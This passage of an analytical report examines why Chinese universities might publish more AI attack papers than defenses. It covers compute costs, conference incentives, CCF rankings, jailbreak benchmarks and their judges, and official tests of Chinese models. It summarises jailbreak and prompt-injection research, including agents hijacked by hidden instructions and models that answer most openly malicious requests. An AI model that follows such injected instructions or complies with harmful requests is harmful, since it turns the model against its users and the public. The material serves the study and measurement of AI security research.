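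More Western philanthropy may not lead to more defenses, because donors can also fund red teaming. Researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, for example, co-wrote the well-known 2023 paper on automatically generated jailbreaks. Much of the money also goes to organizations outside universities, whose papers do not count in this comparison. The Chinese funding gap could still raise the ratio of attacks to defenses if poorly funded doctoral students choose quick, inexpensive projects and most of those are attacks.

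### Can a shortage explain a national difference?

A shortage of computing power can explain a national difference only if it is worse, or has a stronger effect, at Chinese universities. Export controls and tight domestic supply make a worse shortage there plausible. But a difference in national supply does not show how many GPUs a doctoral student in Hangzhou can use compared with one in Pittsburgh.

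Even a much worse shortage of computing power in China might have only a modest effect on the ratio of attacks to defenses. Suppose Chinese and Western groups each plan 100 attack papers and 100 defense papers, and 50 of each group's defenses require training. The shortage makes Western researchers replace 5 of those 50 with attacks, and Chinese researchers replace 15. The Western ratio becomes 105 to 95, or 1.11, and the Chinese ratio 115 to 85, or 1.35. The Chinese ratio is then 1.22 times the Western one, although the shortage displaced three times as many Chinese defenses. The effect would be smaller if some researchers switched to defenses that need little computing power, such as filters, instead of attacks.

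If cost matters, well-equipped Chinese institutes should publish more defenses per attack than Chinese universities do. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a natural test case because it is large and state-backed, but no published count appears to separate its attacks from its defenses. The few examples already described include both a stress test and a defense. A state laboratory might also favor defenses for reasons unrelated to its computing power, so a high share of defenses would not by itself show that cost matters.

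The three defenses from Concordia AI's newsletter fit the cost explanation slightly better. Two involved training a model, and both had authors at Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Chinese University of Hong Kong, neither of which is a mainland university. The third paper, written entirely at a mainland university, describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity, which should need less computing power. But three papers are far too few to establish a pattern, and an outside co-author does not always provide extra GPUs.

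Chinese researchers were already much stronger in robustness than in interpretability by 2020, two years before the first US restrictions. The restrictions therefore cannot have caused China's lean toward adversarial research, though they could have changed the balance of attacks and defenses within it.

A better test would sort defense papers by whether the defense required training and record the reported hardware. If limited computing power explains the shortfall in defense papers, Chinese universities should trail Western ones most in defenses that retrain large models, and hardly at all in filters and other defenses that need little computing power. A similar shortfall in both would suggest a different cause.

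## Conference acceptance and academic rewards

Even researchers with ample computing power might choose to work on attacks if attacks were easier to publish. Computer scientists present much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers reject most submissions. In 2025 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading security conference, accepted 257 of 1,740 submissions, or 14.8%, according to *中国计算机学会(CCF)推荐学术会议-A(网络与信息安全)*, a blog post that reproduces the next year's call for papers. With so few papers accepted, even a small advantage for attacks could influence what researchers work on.

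### Why one failure is enough

An attack paper only has to show that a system can fail, and one success against one version of one model is enough. A defense paper claims that a whole class of attacks will not work, so reviewers expect wide testing, which makes defenses resource-intensive. They can also reasonably ask for tests against attackers who adapt to the defense. Zhang describes defensive claims as "implicitly universal", whereas attack claims "need only be existential".

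Attack researchers can also choose favorable conditions. Gradient inversion, for example, often recovers private data best when a device's update comes from a single training example. An attack paper can report a striking result under that condition, while a defense has to work in the larger, messier settings people actually use.

New products make it easier to write a novel attack paper. Each new chat model or interface is another target, and showing that a known technique works on it may be enough for a paper. Novelty matters a great deal to security reviewers. In interviews for *The Experts’ Insights on the Peer Review Process of Evaluating Security Papers*, 19 participants named novelty as a criterion, nine named correctness, and seven named the quality of the evaluation.

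Zhang also argues that a surprising weakness makes a better story than a gradual improvement in protection. An attack paper can simply show that one of a trusted system's assumptions is false. A defense paper may also have to show that its method does not undermine other protections, since a change that makes a model more robust can weaken its privacy. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, surveyed 35 techniques for making machine learning more trustworthy and found that each typically addresses a single risk. They brought 11 of these into a common test framework, and the results depended partly on the order in which they applied the techniques. Eleven techniques make 55 possible pairs, and there are more combinations when order and groups of three are included.

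Finally, Zhang thinks that attacks keep their prestige longer than defenses. Researchers tend to regard a new weakness as a basic discovery about how models work, even after developers have fixed it, but they often see a defense as a temporary repair. In certified robustness, for example, methods that give a meaningful guarantee for a small model often don't scale to a larger one, so researchers have to start another round of work.

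These arguments are plausible, but Zhang supports them mainly with remarks from SoK papers, not with records of reviewers' decisions. The interviews show that reviewers value novelty, but not that they consider attacks more novel than defenses. In its call for papers, IEEE S&P asks for attacks with "novel insights, techniques, or results", so testing a known jailbreak on another chat model might not qualify.

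### Defenses that failed after publication

Reviewers have good reason to be strict with defenses. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that later tests showed most new defenses against adversarial examples to be flawed, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defense came out. They warn that research on language models could repeat the pattern.

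Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reports having broken more than 30 published defenses. One of the latest was a defense for image classifiers accepted by IEEE S&P. The defense paper claimed more than 60% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits, under conditions where no classifier could do better than random guessing, or 10%. Carlini found an error in the test code, and correcting a single line reduced the accuracy to zero. He also broke both repairs that the defense's designers proposed. The year before, the same conference had accepted another defense with impossible claims.

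Research on chat models has had similar problems. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that several recent defenses had no adaptive evaluation, a stronger test in which the attacker knows the defense. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, notes that a model trained on a limited set of handwritten attacks may fail against new ones, even in the same situation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defenses with attacks that adapted to them and broke all 12 fully or substantially.

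This history supports Zhang's point that a convincing defense is hard to produce, but it complicates the claim that a defense is hard to publish. Reviewers accepted many of these papers despite weak tests, so they evidently don't always apply the standard Zhang describes, although they should.

Breaking defenses also does not necessarily make the literature more attack-heavy. If every defense led to one attack paper and every such attack led to one new defense, both counts would grow equally and the ratio of attacks to defenses would move toward 1. For example, adding 50 papers of each kind to a field with 124 attacks and 100 defenses would lower its ratio from 1.24 to 1.16. A single paper that breaks 12 defenses adds only one attack paper to the count, so it raises the ratio less than 12 separate attack papers would.

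### Attacks and defenses by conference

Zhang recorded the venue of each paper cited in the 16 SoK papers. Papers from security venues included 189 attacks and 90 defenses, a ratio of 2.10. Those from AI venues included 332 attacks and 297 defenses, a ratio of 1.12. By the earlier formula, the security ratio is 1.88 times the AI ratio, with a 95% interval of about 1.40 to 2.53, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

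The ratios for individual conferences vary much more:

| Conference | Field | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
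| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | AI in general | 0.71 |

All four security conferences publish more attacks than defenses, and Zhang concludes that this is probably a norm of security research rather than the taste of one set of reviewers. The ratio of attacks to defenses is even higher in computer vision, but the most extreme ratios may be based on very few papers, since a ratio of 17.00 could mean 17 attacks and one defense.

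However, these figures count only papers that reviewers had already accepted and that SoK authors later chose to cite. Without the number of attacks and defenses submitted to each conference, we cannot calculate acceptance rates or tell whether reviewers prefer attacks. Suppose a security conference received 420 attack papers and 100 defense papers, and accepted 15% of the attacks and 30% of the defenses. It would publish 63 attacks and 30 defenses, which matches Zhang's ratio of 2.10, even though defenses were twice as likely to be accepted.

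The choice of SoK papers may also have affected the conference ratios. The review of certified robustness supplied 162 defense citations, and papers on this mathematical subject probably appear mostly at machine learning conferences. If 100 of the 297 defenses from AI venues came only from that review, leaving them out would raise the AI ratio from 1.12 to 1.69. The review of black-box attacks could have had the opposite effect, since leaving out 100 of its attacks would lower the AI ratio to 0.78. The 2021 review of computer vision research offers some independent support for the contrast within AI, as it also found a much larger share of defenses at machine learning venues than at vision venues.

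Part of the difference between security and AI conferences comes from their rules about subject matter. For its 2027 security symposium, USENIX invites both attacks and defenses, but every paper must describe a deliberate attacker and how practical the attack is. Work on robustness to ordinary noise in the data is out of scope and fits better at AI conferences, though some of it could count as defense research under a broad definition.

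Differences in reviewing could matter too. Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense against adversarial examples at a top security conference before he did. He excluded machine learning conferences because they accept too many defense papers. His remark was only an aside, but it suggests that machine learning conferences' lower ratios of attacks to defenses may partly reflect an easier standard for defenses.

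Including rejected papers would better test reviewers' preferences. ICLR makes its submissions public, including many of those it rejects, so a researcher could label each one as an attack or a defense and compare acceptance rates. Adding the authors' institutions would show whether any advantage for attacks was larger for Chinese groups.

### How the choice of venue affects national ratios

Even if Chinese and Western researchers behave identically at each kind of venue, their overall ratios will differ if they publish in different places. Take Zhang's figures for AI and security venues and apply them to every country. About 53% of the attack and defense papers at AI venues are then attacks, compared with 68% at security venues. A country's ratio depends only on how it divides its papers between the two:

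| Share at AI venues | Share at security venues | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.26 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.84 |

A country with the last mix would publish 1.46 times as many attacks per defense as one with the first mix. Someone who compared only the totals could mistake this for a difference in national attitudes. The mix of venues could raise the ratio of ratios to at most 1.88, if one country published only at security venues and the other only at AI venues. A true figure of 2 or 3 would need another explanation, or a more detailed one that separated computer vision from machine learning.

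There is no sign in recent conference figures that China publishes relatively more at security venues. Compared with the United States, it did better at ICLR, an AI conference, than at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). American authors had 97 accepted papers at NDSS in 2025 and Chinese authors had 96, according to NDSS (2025). *AI研究格局巨變*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, reports from an analysis of 5,356 papers that mainland China had 43.7% of the accepted papers at ICLR in 2026 and the United States had 31.9%.

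If that pattern held for safety research, the choice of venue would slightly lower China's ratio of attacks to defenses. For example, if American groups published 30% of their attack and defense papers at security venues, the two countries' relative strengths at NDSS and ICLR would imply about 24% for Chinese groups, and a Chinese ratio 0.96 times the American one. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures cover two conferences in different years and include papers on every subject. Chinese groups' tendency to study models that handle images could also raise China's ratio.

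The venue-mix calculation does not show that venues cause researchers to write attacks, because researchers who already have an attack paper may prefer to send it to a security conference. Venues can change the balance of attacks and defenses in a full count, including preprints, only if researchers choose different projects to suit them. In a count limited to certain conferences, the balance could also change if researchers sent the same papers to different venues.

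### Ranked venues and Chinese careers

Chinese researchers often consider rankings when choosing where to publish. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. The current edition of its list is the seventh, updated in March 2026 (NeverGpDzy, 2026, *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)*).

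*CCF评级AI方向整理* ("CCF Ratings for AI") puts NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, CVPR and ICCV in class A, the top class, and ECCV in class B. The leading security conferences, including IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS, are also in class A. A Chinese researcher can therefore earn the same rating for a paper at CVPR, which leans toward attacks (4.64 per defense in Zhang's sample), as for one at AAAI, which leans toward defenses (0.71 attacks per defense).

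Universities adapt the CCF's ratings. Beijing Jiaotong University's recommended list for cybersecurity puts the CCF's class A security venues in an A+ class and most other class A venues, including those for AI, one step lower. This gives a cybersecurity researcher there a reason to favor security conferences, which are more attack-heavy than AI conferences, though the list ranks a defense at USENIX Security as highly as an attack.

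Doctoral students may need publications for their degrees. Tsinghua University's computer science degree committee approved the university's *清华大学计算机学科群推荐学术会议和期刊列表（TH-CPL）* (2019) to support its basic requirements for students' research results. The list has two classes and encourages students to aim for the higher one first. Beijing Jiaotong's list also uses its ratings.

Chinese universities directly link professors' promotions and performance reviews to the CCF's ratings, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone. Many universities also used to pay cash bonuses for papers in prestigious international journals. In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop tying rewards directly to the number of papers in the Science Citation Index, a leading index of journals, and to give more weight to the quality of selected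 work. Publishing in a highly rated venue was still an advantage after the reform.

Whether a paper can count as a "representative work" still depends partly on where it appeared. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under certain US sanctions. The CCF called for a boycott and threatened to remove the conference from its list. NeurIPS apologized and clarified its policy, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body for scientific societies, nevertheless stopped taking applications for funding to attend that year's conference. *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, reports that CAST also would not accept papers from the conference as representative works in applications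 for CAST projects, although Chinese academic societies could still recognize the papers' scholarly influence.

### Do rankings change where researchers submit?

Submissions to NDSS almost doubled, from 694 for the 2024 conference to 1,311 for 2025. Program co-chair Christina Pöpper noted that Chinese rankings had just upgraded NDSS to a top venue, and speculated that this had brought in many more papers from Chinese authors. Growing interest in AI probably contributed as well. AI security was the most common subject among both accepted and rejected papers, according to NDSS statistics.

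The CCF moved the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from class A to class B in 2026, yet Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. Leiphone concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of CCF ratings. But the submission deadline was January 31, according to myhuiban's conference listing, *IJCAI 2026*, and the new edition of the CCF list dates from March. Many authors may have submitted before they knew about the downgrade, so the next conference will be a better test of the ratings' influence.

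Chinese authors had 541 papers accepted at IJCAI, an acceptance rate of about 13.3%, compared with 32.8% for Austrian authors. A low acceptance rate reduces the number of Chinese papers, but it changes their ratio of attacks to defenses only if reviewers accept the two kinds of paper at different rates. IJCAI did not report separate acceptance rates for attacks and defenses.

### Hiring and tenure at Western universities

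Western academics also need papers at respected venues. American universities usually employ a new professor for several years before deciding whether to grant tenure, a permanent position. Publications are an important part of that decision, along with grants, teaching and letters from outside experts. Doctoral students who want academic jobs face similar pressure to publish, even where their university sets no fixed publication requirement.

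Some Western departments have venue lists too. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* lists the conferences and journals that its computer scientists consider acceptable. It also marks the conferences that appear on CSRankings, a website that ranks departments by their faculty's papers at selected conferences. Unlike the CCF, the department says that the order of its list is not a ranking.

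Formal grading also exists outside China. ICORE, a conference ranking with Australasian origins, gives IJCAI its highest grade, A*, while the CCF now puts it in class B. Australian and Chinese researchers could therefore have different reasons to submit the same paper to IJCAI.

The main difference seems to be that Chinese universities rely more on official classifications of publication venues, while American tenure decisions depend more on the judgment of colleagues and outside experts. It is unclear which system puts more pressure on researchers to publish, or whether extra pressure leads to more attacks than defenses.

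### More papers of every kind

Chinese academic rewards seem to encourage researchers to publish more papers at highly rated venues, but not attacks in particular. None of the lists described here gives an attack more credit than a defense. A reward that increases both kinds of paper by the same proportion doesn't change the ratio of attacks to defenses.

Researchers respond to incentives on how many papers they submit. In 2026, IJCAI introduced a $100 fee for additional papers by authors with more than one submission. The share of submissions whose authors had no other paper at the conference rose from 25% to 40%, according to Leiphone. But the fee was the same for attacks and defenses, so it gives no reason to expect a change in the ratio between them.

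Pressure to publish could still favor attacks indirectly if they take less time. A student who needs a class A paper before graduating may choose an attack on a new chat model over a defense that requires months of testing. Western students have deadlines too, so this could explain a national difference only if Chinese requirements were stricter or attacks helped Chinese students more in meeting them. The pressure could instead favor defenses if reviewers at some AI conferences accept them without adaptive evaluation, since a weakly tested defense may then be the quicker way to earn a degree.

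Venue ratings could also indirectly raise a university's ratio of attack to defense papers, but the effect is probably modest. Suppose an A+ rating for security venues led a university's researchers to publish 50% of their attack and defense papers there instead of 30%. If they also changed their projects to match the usual mix at those venues, their ratio would rise by 13%, from 1.34 to 1.52. If they sent the same papers to different conferences, the ratio would not change.

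## Safety benchmarks and the attack success rate

A public safety benchmark supplies test questions and a way to score the answers, so it can save a student on a paper deadline a lot of time. If benchmarks save more time on attacks than on defenses, they could raise the ratio of attacks to defenses wherever researchers use them.

### How a benchmark scores an attack

A benchmark of this kind has a fixed list of forbidden requests, one or more target models, and a judge (a person or program) that decides whether each answer counts as a success. Researchers usually send the models the unaltered requests first and count the refusals, then apply the attack and count again. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) add a fourth component, the rule for combining several attempts at the same request into one result.

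Under a common rule, a request counts as a success if any attempt works, so the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts works is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw a similar effect without using any attack. They put 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. Their stricter judge found no successes when the model answered each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when it answered each 100 times.

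Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. For example, one attack may score 65% and another 40% because their designers allowed different numbers of attempts or counted different things as success.

### One number for attacks, several for defenses

A shared benchmark makes an attack paper quick to write. The requests, target models, judge and scores of earlier attacks already exist, so a researcher only has to add a new method, run it and report a higher attack success rate.

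A defense paper can't rely on the attack success rate alone, because a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero. Researchers also have to measure wrongful refusals and lost usefulness. Some benchmarks help with this. JailbreakBench, for example, pairs its 100 forbidden requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. If a defense lowers the attack success rate but causes more wrongful refusals, reviewers may disagree about whether it is an improvement.

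Benchmarks also save defenders work, because a benchmark with ready-made attacks spares the researcher from programming each one. It doesn't reduce the computing needed for testing, which took about nine-tenths of the total in the earlier example of a defense paper. Benchmarks therefore probably favor attacks, but by less than the contrast between one number and several suggests.

### How judges inflate success rates

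The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with three judges. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score. The third judge is a language model with a scoring guide, which checks whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. These are the average success rates for four of the attacks and for all eight:

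| Kind of attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model with scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Keyword matching ranks these four attacks in the reverse order of the scoring guide. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, but Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers that one model gave to the language attack. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, so the answer contained no refusal phrase and nothing harmful.

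*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a larger set of answers. When a jailbreak failed and the model only restated the request, keyword matching still counted 88% of the answers as successes. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used American-led benchmark, counted 64%, and a judge with a checklist written for each question counted 5%. Yet most of the 37 jailbreak studies reviewed in the paper relied on keywords.

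GuidedBench also reports that some attacks with published success rates above 90% reached about 30% at best on its benchmark. That drop overstates how inflated the published rates were, because the benchmark uses revised questions and gives partial credit. An answer with half of the items on the checklist counts as half a success.

A judge can get the overall success rate nearly right while misjudging many individual answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels. In one dataset of 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, people marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's accuracy figures imply that JailbreakBench's judging instructions, run on a newer model, marked about 85, of which about 30 were wrong, and missed about 18 real successes. The two kinds of error largely canceled out, so the judge's success rate was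 26%, close to the 22% from human labels. The best of the six judges marked about 77, of which about 10 were wrong.

Inflated attack success rates can affect which papers get written. A lenient judge counts some harmless answers as successful attacks, which may make a weak attack look publishable and a defense look less effective. But it also raises the success rate before the defense is applied, so the defense can show a larger reduction.

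### How the questions change the result

The choice of questions can change the success rate as much as the judge does. *Flames* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared its Chinese-language benchmark with two earlier ones. ChatGPT failed on 1.63% of the questions in one of the earlier benchmarks, 3.1% in the other and 53.09% in the new one. *Flames* kept a question only if it had already drawn a bad answer from at least one model. It also gave a safe answer full marks only if the answer pointed out the harm in the question.

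Requests that a model would answer without any attack can also inflate an attack's success rate. According to Huang, Wang and colleagues, the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B does not refuse about 40% of the requests in AdvBench, a test set from the Carnegie Mellon-led attack paper of 2023. An attack that had no effect could therefore still score about 40% on that model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a defense paper, likewise found that unaltered requests from JailbreakBench often succeeded on older models and sometimes on newer ones.

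### Chinese benchmarks and their Western counterparts

FLAMES, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, contains 2,251 questions written by crowd workers about fairness, safety, morality, legality and data protection, including traditional Chinese values such as harmony. Its designers report paying about 10 yuan per question and 2 yuan to label each of some 22,900 answers, which comes to roughly 68,000 yuan, or $10,000. That is far more than the computing cost of either example paper in the earlier section. Later researchers can use the 1,000 public questions for free.

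The laboratory also led SALAD-Bench, with co-authors at mainland and Hong Kong universities. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes about 21,000 basic questions in 66 categories, 4,000 multiple-choice questions and two special sets. One set has 5,000 questions with attacks built in and is mainly for testing defenses. Its designers produced about 240,000 candidates and kept those that drew the most unsafe answers. The other set has 200 questions with protective instructions added and is for testing attacks. The set for testing defenses is 25 times as large as the one for testing attacks, though this reflects how easily software can generate attacks more than it reflects the designers' priorities.

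*TeleAI-Safety*, from December 2025, comes from a research institute of the state-owned company China Telecom, with several university co-authors. It includes 19 attack methods, 29 defense methods and 19 judging methods, along with 342 test requests and results for 14 models. Its designers say that earlier frameworks balanced attacks, defenses and judging poorly. Their counts allow a comparison:

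| Framework | Led from | Attack methods | Defense methods | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | United States | 18 | None listed | – |
| EasyJailbreak | Fudan University | 12 | None listed | – |
| PandaGuard | Chinese research institutes | 19 | 12 | 1.58 |
| AISafetyLab | Tsinghua University | 13 | 16 | 0.81 |
| TeleAI-Safety | China Telecom | 19 | 29 | 0.66 |

As with the surveys, these ratios mostly reflect other researchers' work. The table may also understate HarmBench's work on defense, since the paper presents a way to train a more robust model. The two frameworks led by Chinese universities don't share a preference for attacks: one lists no defenses, and the other lists more defenses than attacks.

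Even TeleAI-Safety favors attacks in some ways. It introduces a new attack and a new judge but no new defense. Its tables compare the 29 defenses by attack success rate but don't show how often each defense causes a model to wrongly refuse harmless requests. Researchers also have a lot of room to pick a flattering judge. In the TeleAI-Safety results, the same attack on the same model succeeded 2% of the time when scored by some judges and 98% when scored by others.

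### Moving benchmark papers to the attack column

This report counts benchmark papers as neither attacks nor defenses. A benchmark that contains jailbreaks could be mistaken for an attack paper, and FLAMES reports an attack success rate. If benchmarks were counted as attacks or defenses, Chinese and Western universities could appear to differ even if their other research in both categories were identical.

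Suppose Chinese and Western universities each publish 60 attack papers and 50 defense papers, but Chinese universities also publish 40 benchmark papers and Western ones only 10:

| Where benchmark papers go | Chinese ratio | Western ratio | Ratio of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither column | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Attacks | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| Defenses | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Chinese universities look 43% more attack-heavy if benchmarks are counted as attacks, and more defensive by about as much if benchmarks are counted as defenses. This happens even when the labeler treats both groups alike, because one group has more benchmark papers. It is unclear whether Chinese universities really do publish proportionally more of them.

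### Official demand for tests in China

Chinese regulation creates demand for safety tests. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it follows a 2024 document that had more force than a recommendation. That document set the criteria for a security assessment under China's rules on generative AI, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

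The standard requires providers to keep question banks, including the bank of at least 2,000 questions described earlier. According to a summary by the company Tech Jack Solutions, at least 90% of a model's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of 300 questions drawn from a bank of forbidden ones, and refuse no more than 5% of harmless ones.

A company can meet these requirements with question banks, filters and safety training. Inventing a new jailbreak doesn't help it comply, and the limit on wrongful refusals favors defenses that keep a model useful. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, the 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* applies to service providers, so its direct effect on universities is small. But it does influence research, since TeleAI-Safety's 12 risk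 categories, which include political risk, draw on it.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, runs a separate testing program that began in April 2024. According to ChinAI, CAICT invited companies to register their models for the 2026 round of tests in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publish results. Test subjects include coding models, AI agents and smartphones. In July 2025, CAICT graded 15 models on a four-level risk scale. Most of the results in its later research report are anonymous, so they are hard for a university group to build on.

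This program mainly produces tests, but it also uses attacks. CAICT's first round in 2024 examined protection against prompt injection and similar attacks, so someone had to supply them. Researchers who do so could later publish a new method as an attack paper, but there is no sign that this happens often. Chinese regulation of the most advanced models does not require regular red teaming, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing.

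Like China, the European Union requires testing, and its AI Act specifies adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models. This is closer to a direct demand for attacks than a Chinese refusal test is.

### A largely shared benchmark culture

Researchers in China and the West use many of the same tools. TeleAI-Safety took its initial pool of questions from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which have Western origins, and from GuidedBench, which comes from Hong Kong. Nguyen and colleagues, who work in Germany and Sweden, used Alibaba's Qwen3 as both a target and a judge. A CAICT policy report translated in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* also cites JailbreakRadar, a jailbreak study from a German research center.

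Shared benchmarks could explain a national difference only if Chinese researchers relied on them more than Western researchers do, or gained more from a higher score. No study seems to have compared how often the two groups use them.

The clearest Chinese specialty is testing in Chinese, which does not obviously favor attacks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming, lists two large benchmarks for Chinese models, SafetyPrompts and SC-Safety. Both report a model's safety score instead of an attack success rate, so they are as useful to developers of safer models as to researchers with new attacks.

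## Chinese chat models as easy targets

Chinese universities might also publish more attacks because Chinese chat models are easy to break. This explanation requires that Chinese models be easier to misuse than Western ones, and that Chinese researchers attack them because they are readily available. Official tests partly support the first claim, but there is very little evidence for the second.

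### How well Chinese models resist misuse

In *Red Lines*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) writes that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure matches a result in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), for which the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones. The twelvefold difference applies to R1-0528, which CAISI found to be the most secure of the three, and to agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions divert an agent from its user's task.

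A ratio of 12 doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. In a separate test using a common jailbreak, CAISI found that R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In the summary, Remler doesn't say which version CAISI tested. R1-0528 was about a year old when *Red Lines* came out in June 2026, and DeepSeek had since released V4-Pro. The US government also has an interest in the result. The evaluation was part of a White House plan to assess Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented it as proof that "American AI dominates".

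CAISI's later results are more mixed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

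British tests also found weak safeguards against hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a similar result for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both studies measured hacking ability, and neither reports how well American safeguards would have done on the same tasks. The Kimi K3 comparison used American models with some safeguards switched off.

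The setup matters in the GLM-5.2 assessment too. CAISI tested the security of the American models as the public uses them, with any filters their developers had added. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, as someone who downloaded them might. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese companies' own services could give different results. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing closed models with open-weight ones rather than from the models' country of origin.

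### Large differences among Chinese models

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares how DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 answer harmful requests in Chinese and English. The researchers work at Beihang University, the Chinese security company 360 and elsewhere. They found that the models did worse in English, by an average of 21.7 percentage points.

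Almost all of the gap comes from R1, which gave unsafe answers 39.8 percentage points more often in English than in Chinese. For V3 the difference was 3.6 points, and in one of the four categories V3 did slightly worse in Chinese.

Ying and colleagues also tested five other Chinese models. These are the average shares of unsafe answers across the four categories, with no jailbreak:

| Model | Developer | Chinese requests | English requests |
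|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 3.6% | – |
| Hunyuan-turbo | Tencent | 3.9% | – |
| Moonshot-v1 | Moonshot AI | 6.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | ByteDance | 18.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 22.5% | 62.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 26.6% | – |

Alibaba made both the model with the lowest rate and the one with the highest, so a model's developer, let alone its country, is a poor predictor of how easy it is to misuse. The differences were even larger with jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers 95–100% of the time in many categories, while Hunyuan's average was 1.9%.

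The study includes no Western chat models, so it can't show whether Chinese models are weaker than Western ones. Its categories come from Chinese regulation and include violations of "core socialist values", which American developers would have little reason to train against.

In a broader pilot study, the organization Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models from several countries without using jailbreaks. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon3 were the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind.

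Newer models may behave differently from these. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and later covers GLM-5.4. Both came out after the official tests of their predecessors. The evidence so far suggests that several leading Chinese models resist misuse less well than the best closed American ones, but this is not true of every Chinese model or every kind of attack.

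### Why a weak model may not lead to more attack papers

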